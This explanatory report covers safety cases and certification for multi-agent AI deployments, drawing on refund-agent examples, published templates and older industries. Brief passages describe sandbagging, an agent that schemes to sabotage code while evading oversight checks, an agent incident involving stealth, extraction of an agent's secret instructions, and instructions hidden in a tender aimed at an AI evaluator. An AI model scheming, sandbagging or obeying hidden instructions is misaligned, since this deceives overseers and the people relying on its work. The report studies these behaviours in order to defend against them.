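# Certification workflows and safety-case templates for multi-agent AI systems

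## What is a safety case, and what does it mean to certify a system?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have written safety cases for decades in fields such as nuclear power, aviation, rail and defence, and in many of these a regulator must find the argument convincing before the system may operate. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the wave of interest in safety cases for AI from 2024, when the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

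Certifying a system means giving written assurance that it meets specified requirements. *Conformity assessment*, an explanatory page from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines certification as assurance from an independent body, so under that definition a developer cannot certify its own product. When certification is based on a safety case, the applicant writes the safety argument and an independent reviewer looks for flaws in it. Someone with authority over the deployment then permits it, permits it with conditions, or refuses it.

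An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that plans and takes actions such as editing files or making payments to reach a goal. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that act in a shared setting and affect one another's results. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of a company whose customer-support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while its revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. Both agents are doing their jobs, and whether the customer gets the money depends on the operator's instruction about whose decision stands. That instruction is a deployment rule. Deployment rules govern how agents communicate, delegate, vote, share resources or bear losses. The operator might make every block final or send every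 blocked refund to a human manager, and the same two agents would treat customers quite differently under each rule.

### The basic terms

AI researchers have borrowed their definition of a safety case largely from the British military. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), a standard for the ministry's contractors, defines it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument must be sound, convincing and clear enough to follow, and it must establish that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The last phrase matters because nobody can show that a pair of refund agents is safe in general, though a retailer may be able to show that they are safe for complaints about shoes, with refunds of up to £200, in a shop where a manager reads the escalations.

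"Safe" also has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary speech. The ministry defines it as freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm, so a safe system may still cause some harm, and someone must decide how much is tolerable. A hazard is an item, event, activity or situation that could cause injury or damage property or the environment. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity.

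Suppose the support agent keeps promising a refund and the revenue agent keeps blocking it, so a customer with a valid claim never gets paid. That loop is a hazard. The retailer can reduce the risk by sending a claim to a manager after the second block. Some risk remains, because the manager may be away for a week or may approve the revenue agent's decision without checking it. Engineers call this the residual risk.

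A safety case has to state the residual risk, and the British procedure also records who accepts it. Under the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a project team records the measures it took and explains why it judged further measures not "reasonably practicable", meaning that the trouble, time and money required would be out of proportion to the risk. If a risk is still unacceptable after every practicable measure, the team must refer it to senior officials, and a written agreement then states when and why they accept the risk.

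A safety case is the whole body of argument and evidence, which may be a few pages for low-risk equipment or a huge file for a nuclear licence. People sign a safety case report, which summarises the case at one moment, rather than the whole case. The Ministry of Defence distinguishes three kinds of signature. Someone who *agrees* a report confirms that, as far as they know, it fairly represents the current situation. Someone who *endorses* it asserts that it meets policy and good practice. Only the person who *authorises* it accepts responsibility.

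A template is a reusable outline of a safety case with blanks that a team fills in for its own system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a template, which lays out a complete case, from a pattern, which is a smaller piece of reasoning that a team can reuse in many cases. A template for the refund agents might include this claim: "Under rule ___, with model versions ___, the agents leave fewer than ___ per cent of valid claims unpaid after five days." The blanks are easy to fill in, but the team still has to explain why its tests support the claim, and that explanation will differ from shop to shop. For this reason, Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal in the AI literature to turn safety-case arguments into fixed standards, since safety cases are valuable because their arguments fit one context.

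A certification workflow is the ordered series of steps from a description of the system to permission, refusal or later withdrawal of permission. Refusal must be a real possibility. The Ministry of Defence accepts "not safe enough" as a valid conclusion for a safety case, and leaves the decision about use to the duty holder, the person legally accountable for safe operation. It also allows a project to go ahead with caveats while some information is missing, but the person in charge must work out how users will learn of the limits, who will enforce them, and whether several limits could interact to make things worse. Limits on agents could interact in this way too. A cap on the size of a single refund and a cap on the number of escalations each seem cautious, but together they could leave expensive claims unresolved.

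### Four documents that people confuse

Suppose a consumer group asks the retailer whether its refund agents are safe, and the retailer hands over a document. It could be any of four kinds, all of which people casually treat as proof that "the AI is certified" or at least "tested".

The first is a test report. ISO defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object. The report might record that the support agent chose the correct refund for 970 of 1,000 old complaints. The reader learns how the agent performed on this measurement, but not whether 970 is good enough or whether next month's complaints will resemble the old ones.

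A system card is a document in which an AI developer describes a model, the results of its tests and the decision to release it. A card can include unwelcome findings and difficult decisions. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic explained that it had decided against general release because of the model's large increase in capabilities, and would offer the model only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The card for the later Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes cybersecurity results from what Anthropic describes as its internal evaluation suite. Cards may also cover outside testing, but the developer decides what to publish and whether to release the model. The card is also incomplete for the retailer's purposes, because the developer wrote it without knowing about the refund rule or the second agent.

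The third document is the most likely to mislead, because it really is a certificate from an independent body. ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO (2023) describes as the first management-system standard for AI, sets requirements for the policies and processes by which an organisation manages its AI. Auditors check whether a company meets those requirements. ISO explains that the standard manages AI risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications", so a company can keep its certificate while two of its agents prevent customers from getting their refunds. ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, has the same limit. IAF (the International Accreditation Forum) and ISO remind buyers that it defines requirements for an organisation's quality management system and not for its products. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate still has value, and a company can lose it.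 ISO does not certify companies itself, but ISO (2025) has issued a separate standard for the bodies that do, ISO/IEC 42006, which includes procedures for suspending and withdrawing a certificate.

The consumer group wanted the fourth document, a certificate that a specific configuration is acceptable for a specific job in a specific setting. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2012), the standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services, describes the aim of certification as giving confidence that the item fulfils specified requirements. For the refund business, the certificate would have to name both agents, the exact model versions, the rule about blocked refunds and the kinds of complaint covered. The other three documents are still useful as source material. For example, a test report can support a claim in the safety case, and a system card can point the reviewer to known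 weaknesses. Lee and colleagues suggest that whoever validates an AI safety case could check its alignment with standards such as ISO 42001, which would be relevant to a claim like "someone will act when the alarm goes off".

### Checking a list or judging an argument

A certifier can issue the fourth kind of certificate by two routes. Under prescriptive certification, the authority publishes a list of requirements and the applicant shows that the system meets each one. The reviewer needs to be able to measure and compare, and two competent reviewers should reach the same answer. The people who wrote the list made the difficult judgments, perhaps years earlier. If they overlooked a hazard, a reviewer who spots it may have no grounds to refuse the certificate.

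In certification by safety case, the authority sets a goal, the applicant chooses how to reach it and argues that the choice was sound, and the reviewer tries to show that it wasn't. For example, the Ministry of Defence prescribes no particular methods or tools for safety analysis, but expects the contractor to justify its approach in the safety case.

This requires far more of the reviewer. The Ministry of Defence wants people to challenge the arguments and evidence throughout the life of the system "in an attempt to refute them", and if new evidence undermines an argument that everybody had accepted, the whole case comes into question. A reviewer cannot do that from a checklist. They need to know the system well enough to imagine how it might fail, have access to the records that would show it failing, and be independent of the people who want it certified. The ministry's independent safety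 auditors come from outside the contractor's organisation, and the contractor must give them reasonable access to the safety information and declare early if something, such as a foreign export control, prevents this. For the refund agents, the equivalent information would be the full instructions to both agents and the logs of what they did.

In practice the routes overlap. The ministry's standard lists many things that a contractor "shall" do, such as keeping a log of every hazard, and under it, compliance with existing regulations may sometimes be enough to satisfy a safety requirement. The routes differ mainly in who is responsible for noticing what the list leaves out.

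For AI, that difference favours the safety case. Lee and colleagues point out that older engineering relied on precise specifications and behaviour that engineers understood, whereas developers discover many of an AI model's capabilities only after training it, and a supplier may update the model without the system's owner having any say. This makes it hard to write a good list of requirements, but it also makes a safety case's argument harder to write and harder to attack. A reviewer who doesn't know what the model will do next month can't say much about it, even if the applicant uses a better format.

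Safety engineers warn of "paper safety", where a safety case exists to rubber-stamp a decision. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers could fall into this without meaning to, because much of the work on AI safety cases tries to justify a finished model at release. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they didn't crash during tests. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt goes further, arguing that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to gather evidence about risk throughout development.

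Their criticism seems right for the companies that train models. It applies less well to the retailer, which bought its models and had no control over how they were trained. But the retailer designed the deployment rules, so it can explain why it chose them, what it tried first and what it changed. This is the sort of evidence the safety engineers are asking for.

In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) proposes a certification procedure for such rules that borrows from both traditions. As in a prescriptive test, the certifier first sets failure budgets, the highest failure rates it will accept, and rejects any rule that exceeds them in trials. The applicant must also make a safety case, arguing that the trials resemble the real deployment and listing what could prove that argument wrong.

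### Three agents and a shared job

Refund disputes are hard to quantify, so here is a simpler example. Three coding agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units of compute, and a shared job needs 10 units. Together they have 12, which is enough for the job, but no agent has enough alone. Each agent chooses how much to contribute. If the total is less than 10, a rule decides which agent the operator shuts down.

A deployment rule of this type is a consequence rule, which decides who bears the loss when the group fails at its task. The operator could wait until the end and then shut down every agent if the pool is still short. It could instead shut down one agent, chosen at random, by a vote among the agents, or for having the least or the most compute. Each of these rules takes a sentence to write, and an engineer setting up the cluster might not think of it as a safety decision.

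The numbers come from Chen's experiments, which did not involve coding agents. In those experiments, language models play a three-round game with abstract "resources". Contributions accumulate across rounds, and the game ends in success as soon as the pool reaches the target. After a failed round, the rule either removes one agent and its remaining resources, or waits. If the pool is short after the last round, every remaining agent is removed. The standard instructions tell each agent to survive and become the richest, which gives it a motive to hold back contributions.

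Removal from the game represents an operator action such as throttling a real agent or shutting it down. Stopping a coding agent doesn't directly hurt anyone, and the Ministry of Defence uses "harm" only for effects on people. If the shared job were a security patch for a hospital, the operator's safety case would therefore also need to show how the job's failure could harm patients.

A certificate for the three coding agents would have to specify the context and the model population as well as the rule. The context is the agents' resources (here 1, 5 and 6) and the total they must reach (10). The model population is the exact set of model versions that act as the agents. Chen offers the procedure for reuse but does not claim that the benchmark's results carry over to other deployments, so the cluster's operator would have to run the trials again with its own agents rather than take the safest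 rule from the paper.

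## How do claims, arguments and evidence fit together?

A retailer with a log of how its refund agents handled past complaints still has to explain why the log is a reason to trust the agents with new ones. Safety engineers often write such explanations in a format called Claims-Arguments-Evidence, or CAE. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test log, a mathematical proof or a record of past operation. An argument is the reasoning that leads from evidence, or from smaller claims, to the claim they support.

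*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) starts with a broad top claim that nobody can prove directly and works down to claims specific enough to test, mainly through two kinds of argument. Decomposition splits a broad claim into parts, and it fails if the author leaves out a part. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about a similar thing that is easier to test, and it fails if the two things differ in a way that matters.

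### A small argument about refunds

Suppose the retailer's top claim is that its two agents are acceptably safe for handling complaints about shoes, with refunds of up to £200, in a shop where a manager reads the escalations. The safety team thinks of two hazards: the agents might leave valid refund requests unpaid, or they might send one customer's personal details to another. The team then splits the top claim into one sub-claim for each hazard.

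The team claims that refunds will remain unpaid after five days for no more than 2 per cent of valid complaints. It can't test a claim about future customers directly, so it substitutes the claim that the agents meet the same limit on 1,000 valid complaints from last year, with the same model versions and refund rule. The evidence is the log of that replay, which shows 11 refunds, or 1.1 per cent, still unpaid after five simulated days.

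The team might have been lucky with its sample, so it also calculates how high the true failure rate could plausibly be. If the true rate were above about 1.8 per cent, the team would see 11 or fewer failures in 1,000 less than one time in twenty. Since 1.8 per cent is below 2 per cent, the result supports the sub-claim with some margin.

Each step also depends on a warrant, a statement that must be true for the step to work. Goemans and colleagues call it a side-claim. The warrant for the split by hazard is that the team has found every hazard that matters and that two acceptable risks don't add up to an unacceptable one. The warrant for the substitution is that last year's complaints resemble next month's in the ways that affect payment. Warrants need support too. For the substitution, the team could check whether the mix of complaints changes much from month to month.

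A defeater is a fact or possibility that, if true, would undermine a claim or a step of the argument. It can attach at any point:

- **To the evidence.** The log may count a claim as paid when the support agent promises the money, even if the money never arrives.
- **To the warrant for the substitution.** A customer in a replay can't write back angrily. Real customers do, and the support agent may respond to anger with promises that the revenue agent then blocks.
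- **To the split by hazard.** Customers may discover that threatening a bad review gets them money they aren't owed, which is a hazard that the team didn't list.

The team can answer a defeater with more evidence, for example by counting the payments again from bank records. It can also change the refund rule, narrow the top claim, or leave the defeater open and say so. Goemans and colleagues want authors to write defeaters into the case so that readers can see how it might fail and where it needs more protection.

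### The same argument in Goal Structuring Notation

The main alternative to CAE is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which also represents an argument as a diagram. It has six kinds of element. One kind of arrow links a goal to whatever supports it, and another links the goal to the background needed to interpret it.

| Purpose | CAE | GSN | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say what must be true | Claim | Goal | At most 2 per cent of valid claims remain unpaid after five days |
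| Explain the step | Argument | Strategy | Deal with each hazard in turn |
| Supply the facts | Evidence | Solution | The log of 1,000 replayed complaints |
| Fix the setting | Wording of the claim | Context | Shoes, refunds up to £200, named model versions |
| Accept something without proof | Unsupported side-claim | Assumption | A manager is at work every weekday |
| Defend a choice | Side-claim | Justification | Why the team chose five days as the limit |

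Goemans and colleagues chose CAE because newcomers find it easier to read. GSN puts context and assumptions in their own boxes, so a reviewer can quickly see where a claim stops applying. This matters for the refund agents because a change to the refund rule changes the context of nearly every goal in the diagram. A team can still make a bad argument in either notation.

### Four reasons why an AI system might be safe

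The notations don't tell anyone what to argue. A paper by Clymer and colleagues from 2024, *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, gave AI researchers a starting list of four kinds of argument:

- **Inability:** the system couldn't cause the harm even if nobody restrained it.
- **Control:** the system might be able to cause the harm, but the safeguards around it would prevent this.
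- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause the harm but will reliably behave well.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that have proved credible judge the system to be safe. This argument is meant for systems too capable for people to assess themselves.

The retailer can't rely much on an inability argument, because an agent that can pay refunds can also pay the wrong ones. It would mostly make a control argument, citing the £200 cap and the manager.

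Developers of large models began with inability arguments, which claim that a model lacks the capability to cause serious harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) sketches such a case for a model that anyone could use. It divides the top claim into "red lines", capabilities that the model must not have, and lists evidence that the model has not crossed them. The paper offers this case as an illustration and does not claim that it would be sufficient.

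Goemans and colleagues then worked out one branch in detail, the claim that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattack. They start with risk models, each consisting of an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, someone without technical expertise uses the AI to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Developers should at least test the risk models with the easiest attacks, because an AI that can't help with a basic attack is unlikely to help with a harder one.

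Nobody can run the real attack as a test, so the developer picks proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues suggest capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. The developer sets a pass mark by working out how well people at different skill levels do without the AI. The developer then claims that the AI cannot raise a non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice".

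A low score supports this claim only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. They should give the model tools, refine the prompts and train it further on similar tasks. They also have to consider sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues treated sandbagging as hypothetical and thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it.

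The template's inability argument is now dated. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) expect inability arguments to stop working for the most capable systems. They cite an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which an OpenAI agent showed stealth and awareness of its situation. The template is still a good guide to reporting a capability test, but a developer of a leading model now probably needs a control argument as well.

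The template is also weak on novel attacks, which developers can't list in advance. For these, Goemans and colleagues rely on three pieces of evidence: monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency procedure for taking the system offline. Feakins and colleagues object that the template links this evidence directly to the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks, with no argument in between.

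The objection is substantive because monitoring shows that the developer would notice an attack, whereas the claim is about whether the attack does unacceptable harm. The missing argument is that the developer can react before much damage occurs. Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters for this argument: harm may arrive faster than anyone can respond, and developers have strong commercial reasons not to shut a product down.

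The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which worked on the template, describes it as a proof of concept. AISI says a full case would also include arguments about people and organisations, for example that the developer has a good safety culture and that staff have the right training.

### A kit of reusable parts

The cyber template supports one kind of argument about one kind of harm. In January 2026, Lee and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, published a more flexible template, with parts that a team can assemble into many different cases. They based it on a review of 112 studies. Many of those studies claimed that a system was "no worse than" some baseline without saying whether the baseline had been shown to be safe. At most a tenth linked claims to monitoring after deployment.

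Lee and colleagues sort claims into three types: assertion-based claims that a system is safe outright, or at least as safe as something else; constrained claims that it is safe within stated limits, such as the retailer's top claim; and capability-limited claims that it is safe because of something it cannot do. Engineers may impose the limit on what it can do, for example by blocking payments above £200, or training may have left the model without the ability or taught it to refuse.

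They list five types of argument:

- **Demonstrative:** several layers of safeguards together meet the safety criteria.
- **Comparative:** the system does no worse than a reference system.
- **Causal:** the team found out why a failure happened and removed the cause.
- **Risk-based:** the estimated risk is below a limit.
- **Normative:** the system follows a recognised standard.

The body of the paper adds a sixth, capability-oriented type, which covers inability and control. The types overlap by design, and a real case will mix them. Normative arguments deserve the most suspicion. Lee and colleagues' example depends on the assumption that no system following the company's safety framework poses an unacceptable risk, and that assumption is harder to defend than most of the claims it might support.

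The evidence comes in seven families: tests and user studies, comparisons with other systems, quantitative risk models, expert judgement, formal proofs, operating records, and studies of a model's internal workings. The retailer's replay log belongs to the first. Bank records of refunds paid would be operating records, and the retailer might obtain a formal proof that its payment software rejects any amount above £200. Lee and colleagues also want teams to judge how independent, recent, representative and reproducible their evidence is, and how much of the system's use it covers.

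Lee and colleagues also give four patterns, reusable pieces of reasoning for recurring problems, and the refund business could use three of them.

Teams use discovery-driven evaluation for hazards that they find only by testing. Suppose a tester gets the support agent to reveal its secret instructions about refunds. The team works out how the trick worked, adds a filter and tests again. It then claims that the leak rate is below a stated limit, and keeps looking for other tricks.

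Continuous evolution is for systems that keep changing. When the supplier updates the model behind the revenue agent, the retailer replays the 1,000 complaints, compares the results with the old version's, and keeps a way to return to that version if the new results are worse.

The threshold-comparator pattern applies when there are several numerical limits. The retailer may want to leave at most 2 per cent of valid claims unpaid and pay at most 1 per cent of invalid ones. A more generous rule makes the first limit easier to meet but the second harder. The team has to say before testing how it will combine the limits and which takes priority, or it will be tempted to choose whichever limit the agents happened to meet.

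The fourth pattern is for marginal risk without ground truth, where nobody knows the right answers and the team can only compare the new system with the old one. Lee and colleagues applied it to a government pilot for evaluating tenders, the bids that companies submit for public contracts. Two officials normally score each bid independently, but in the pilot OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of them. The team gave GPT-4o the bid and the scoring criteria. They did not train it on past decisions, since that would have made it agree with officials for the wrong reason.

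The top claim was that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. On 200 synthetic tenders, pairs of human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0 per cent of the time, compared with 2.8 per cent for pairs of one human and the AI. Lee and colleagues concluded that the government could safely adopt the new process, with continued monitoring.

The case illustrates the format clearly, but the evidence for that conclusion is thin. A difference of 0.2 percentage points on 200 tenders is less than half a tender. The numerical test is also muddled, because Lee and colleagues set a limit of 5 per cent on how much worse the new process may be than the old, but compare that limit with the new process's rate of 2.8 per cent instead of the difference between the two rates. Applied to the difference, the limit would have allowed an inconsistency rate of 8 per cent, well over twice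 the human rate.

The larger problem is the warrant, which treats consistency as a proxy for safety, fairness and reliability, even though two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. A bidder might also hide instructions to the AI in the text of a bid, which would not work on a human official. Synthetic tenders written without hidden instructions would not reveal this vulnerability.

### The system around the model

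In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) at the University of York argue that work on safety cases for the most advanced models has focused too much on the model in isolation. A model that can explain how to make a poison harms people only if someone with bad intentions and the right materials has access to it. A safety case therefore has to cover the people and systems around the model.

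BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The template links four arguments, written in GSN. The top one, on ethics, is that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's freedom are distributed fairly among everyone affected, so that no group carries the risk while others get all the benefit. The next is a safety argument for the whole system, including its operators and backup equipment, both within its intended conditions and outside them. The bottom two are about the AI models, one for models trained for a single purpose and one for general-purpose models. The inability and control arguments of Clymer and colleagues would go at this bottom level.

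One example is a satellite that detects wildfires and alerts the emergency services. The team identified two hazards, a missed fire and a false alarm. To limit missed fires, the system must detect 95 per cent of the active fires that its instrument captures, locate each one to within 200 metres, and warn the emergency services within three hours of the fire's start. To limit false alarms, it must raise no more than the existing service's average of 52 a month. An engineer can test a neural network against these numbers. Unlike a benchmark score for "image recognition", each number also traces back to a hazard, so a reader can see why it's there.

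For the retailer, the BIG template is probably the best outline, because the refund rule, the manager and the customers all belong in the argument about the system. The kit from Lee and colleagues can supply the parts of that argument. Habli and colleagues allow each AI system its own safety argument within a larger case. But when agents affect one another, the case also needs claims about what they do together, which are the main addition in a template for multi-agent systems.

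### A case with a number at the top

Barrett and colleagues tried out a much more ambitious claim. They wanted to test a method for checking whether a decision-maker understands a safety case, and they needed an example case to test it on. They invented RobotCorp, a maker of robots that work alongside people in factories and laboratories, whose chief executive wants programmers to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5. Over twelve weeks, a team of four played the roles of safety experts and decision-makers.

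The top claim is that the agent, including any updates to it, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. The team defined unacceptable harm as a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the whole life of the products that contain the agent's code. So if the agent writes faulty code in its second month and that code causes a robot to injure two people six years later, the harm counts.

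The team then divided the 1 in 10,000 among three sources of harm. It assigned half (1 in 20,000) to human malice and a quarter (1 in 40,000) each to the agent's mistakes and to scheming. Scheming here means that the agent intentionally and covertly pursues an aim that conflicts with the company's.

The warrant for this division is that every possible accident belongs to exactly one branch, with accidents that have several causes going to the branch of the dominant cause. The team had not tried this rule on such accidents and recorded that as a defeater. Counting an accident twice would only make the total too cautious, but it would be dangerous to leave one out because the people working on each branch assumed another branch covered it.

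This could easily happen, because the team wrote only the scheming branch and left malice and mistakes to safety cases outside the project. Three quarters of the budget therefore depended on documents the team did not produce. Within the scheming branch, the agent could do harm through the robots' code or by interfering with the company's own systems, such as finance. The team had not yet divided the 1 in 40,000 between these routes, and the draft assigns all of it to the code route.

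RobotCorp has three lines of defence against harm through the robots' code. The first is an inability argument, taken from Google DeepMind, that Gemini 2.5 lacks the stealth and situational awareness to sabotage code unnoticed. The second is a set of hard physical limits on the robots that no software can override. The third is oversight of the code before it enters the product.

The team's original warrant for oversight, inherited from DeepMind's case, was that a company's checks work as well against an AI as against its human employees. The team withdrew it because nobody had quantified it and no measurement could count against it. They replaced it with the claim that the checks catch at least a certain share of attacks by an adversary that codes as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer and can spread an attack over many small changes. This claim is better because testers could show it to be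 false by planting harmful changes and counting how many get through.

The team had not set a value for the share of attacks the checks must catch. It marked the evidence for the new controls "to be gathered", including the results of planted attacks, a measurement of whether different checking tools miss the same faults, and a timed exercise in shutting the agent down. An earlier review had found only weak support for the inability argument, which the team planned to drop from the next version. The review also listed 18 defeaters, including the lack of a derivation for the 1 in 10,000 figure and of any assessment of how confident anyone should be in it.

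The case had too little evidence to justify deployment, so Barrett and colleagues changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether RobotCorp's head of product development should pay for more work on the controls and the evidence. The case supported the conclusion that someone could make a case for deployment if RobotCorp builds the controls and the evidence meets its targets. The funding decision also needed a comparison of the cost of the controls with the expected gain in productivity, which the team had not made.

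This seems like the right use of an unfinished safety case, as long as the top claim always appears with its status. "Less than 1 in 10,000" looks like a finding, and an executive who reads only the first line could easily mistake it for one.

The retailer would have the same difficulty with DeepMind's argument as RobotCorp. DeepMind wrote its case for use inside Google, under Google's oversight, and for harm so severe that reviewers put the threshold at over $1 billion. A company that buys the model doesn't get the oversight with it. Barrett and colleagues want developers to supply each model with a safety case for using it as a component, stating the conditions the customer must meet, as suppliers in other safety-critical industries do.

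### How doubt adds up

If a top claim depends on five independent smaller claims, all of which must be true, and the team is 95 per cent confident in each, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent.

The five claims may not be independent, since one bad dataset could undermine several at once. Each claim has a 5 per cent chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of these, 25 per cent. The chance that all five are true is therefore at least 75 per cent, however the claims are related. It could be as high as 95 per cent if they would all fail in the same circumstances. To guarantee 95 per cent overall, the team would need 99 per cent confidence in each claim.

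Doubt grows quickly as a safety case gets longer. If a case depends on twenty claims, each with a 95 per cent probability of being true, the probability that all of them are true is 36 per cent if they are independent, and could be as low as zero if they are not.

With backups, by contrast, the top claim holds if any one of them works. Two independent checks that each miss 10 per cent of attacks will together miss only 1 per cent, but if they share a blind spot, they may together miss the full 10 per cent. RobotCorp's team therefore made it a condition that its controls share no way of failing. It also noted that the agent could break this condition by helping to write the checking tools, because the tools may then all have the same blind spots.

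Doubt about an argument is especially damaging to claims about very small risks. Suppose RobotCorp were 95 per cent sure that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, but that the risk would be 1 in 100 if the argument were wrong. The 5 per cent of doubt alone would contribute a risk of 5 in 10,000, five times the target. To meet the target, RobotCorp would need greater confidence in the argument, or some reason to think that the harm would stay small even if the argument failed.

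Many people object to putting such numbers on arguments. Goemans and colleagues refused to set a numerical limit on risk in their cyber template, because nobody could reliably evaluate one, and linking test scores to it would suggest a rigour that the field doesn't have. But they also regret that their template treats every supported claim as simply true, and they suggest giving each claim a probability and carrying the probabilities up through the argument. The two positions are compatible, because a risk limit concerns the chance that an AI causes harm, while these probabilities describe how sure the authors are of their own claims.

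Still, the 95 per cent needs a basis. Statistics can supply a figure for the retailer's replay log, but somebody has to guess one for the warrant that last year's complaints resemble next month's. Multiplying that guess by a measurement makes the result look more solid than it is. Defenders of numbers can reply that people who refuse to guess still have to decide whether to deploy, and that a stated guess is easier to challenge than a vague feeling of confidence.

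The objection that no number covers a hazard nobody thought of is harder to answer. Goemans and colleagues consider this kind of incompleteness perhaps the central problem for AI safety cases. A team can write "we have found all the important hazards" as a separate claim and assign it a large doubt. RobotCorp's team made such a claim and recorded, as a defeater, the possibility that working with the agent would change employees' behavior in unforeseeable ways. The team concluded that more evidence could not remove this defeater.

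Numerical scoring can also put a team at a disadvantage for being honest. A team that writes down twenty assumptions will get a lower score than one that writes down five and omits the rest, even if the two systems are identical. The lower score is more accurate, because the unwritten assumptions are just as doubtful. But if a regulator ranked applicants by score, applicants would soon start leaving assumptions out of their safety cases.

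Habli and colleagues express confidence in words instead of numbers. At important points in the diagram, they attach a separate argument for why a reader should trust that step. The argument attached to the list of hazards, for example, explains how the team generated, reviewed and updated the list. A reviewer can question such an explanation in detail, which is difficult to do with a bare "95 per cent". The weakness is that doubts expressed in words can't be combined numerically, so a reader may find each of twenty explanations convincing without noticing how much doubt they contain together.

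Teams should report numbers where they have counted something, and defend their warrants in words. The arithmetic is then useful mainly for limiting how much confidence a team claims. A team whose case needs twenty separate judgments to be right should not call its conclusion nearly certain. In Chen's procedure for certifying deployment rules, anyone can recompute the failure rate in the trials, but the warrant that the trials resemble the real deployment is a judgment. If a certifier accepts that judgment too easily, a precise failure rate will offer little protection.

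## How have older industries certified by safety case, and did it work?

On 6 July 1988, leaking fuel vapour exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform off the coast of Scotland. The fire burst high-pressure gas pipelines, which fed it, and 167 people died. Government inspectors had visited the platform weeks earlier. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found the inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use" (quoted in Steinzor, 2011, *Lessons from the North Sea*).

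The inquiry changed both who regulated the industry and how. The Department of Energy had been promoting oil production while also regulating its safety, so the government moved safety regulation to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The blog Bud's Offshore Energy quotes Cullen's complaint that many existing regulations "impose solutions rather than objectives". Cullen wanted each operator to identify the major hazards on its own installation and show how it would control them.

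### Offshore oil

The company that runs an offshore platform writes its safety case, or the owner does if the installation is a mobile drilling rig. According to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), the case must show that the company has adequate systems for managing safety and that it has reduced, or will reduce, the risk to people from major accidents to the lowest level that is reasonably practicable. HSE's offshore division then decides whether to accept the case. The rules took effect in May 1993, and after 30 November 1995 nobody could legally operate an installation in British waters without an accepted case.

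That deadline left companies too little time to make all the improvements they needed. HSE therefore accepted many cases on the basis of a continuing improvement programme, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. Some programmes covered hardware as well as analysis, so an accepted case could depend partly on equipment the company had promised but not yet installed.

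The company also has to keep the case up to date. In 2005, HSE relaxed the rules to require a review every five years instead of every three. Steinzor points out that a case then lasted for the life of the installation. The company had to revise it "as appropriate", but didn't have to resubmit it for explicit approval.

"Reasonably practicable" is the hardest part of the test to apply. The idea goes back to a 1949 court case about the death of a National Coal Board employee. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) compared six British industries and found that all of them had adopted it. Some risks are too high for the system to be run at all, and others are so low that they need no further reduction. For risks in between, the company must act unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

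HSE's offshore guidance set the highest tolerable risk at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per worker per year. It valued a life at £1 million, and Steinzor reports that the limit on spending was generally six times that.

Suppose a platform has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a fire that would kill 50 people, and a blast wall would halve that chance. Over 20 years, the wall would save half a life on average (50 × 0.0005 × 20). At £6 million per life, the company would have to build the wall if it cost less than £3 million. HSE wants such calculations only as a supplement to expert judgement, which seems wise, because the result depends heavily on the estimated chance of a fire that has never happened.

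### Nuclear sites, railways and hospitals

The nuclear industry was the first in Britain to adopt safety cases. After a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957, Parliament passed a law in 1959, revised in 1965, that required a licence and a safety case. The company that wants to run a nuclear site writes the case, and the nuclear regulator can withhold or withdraw permission to operate.

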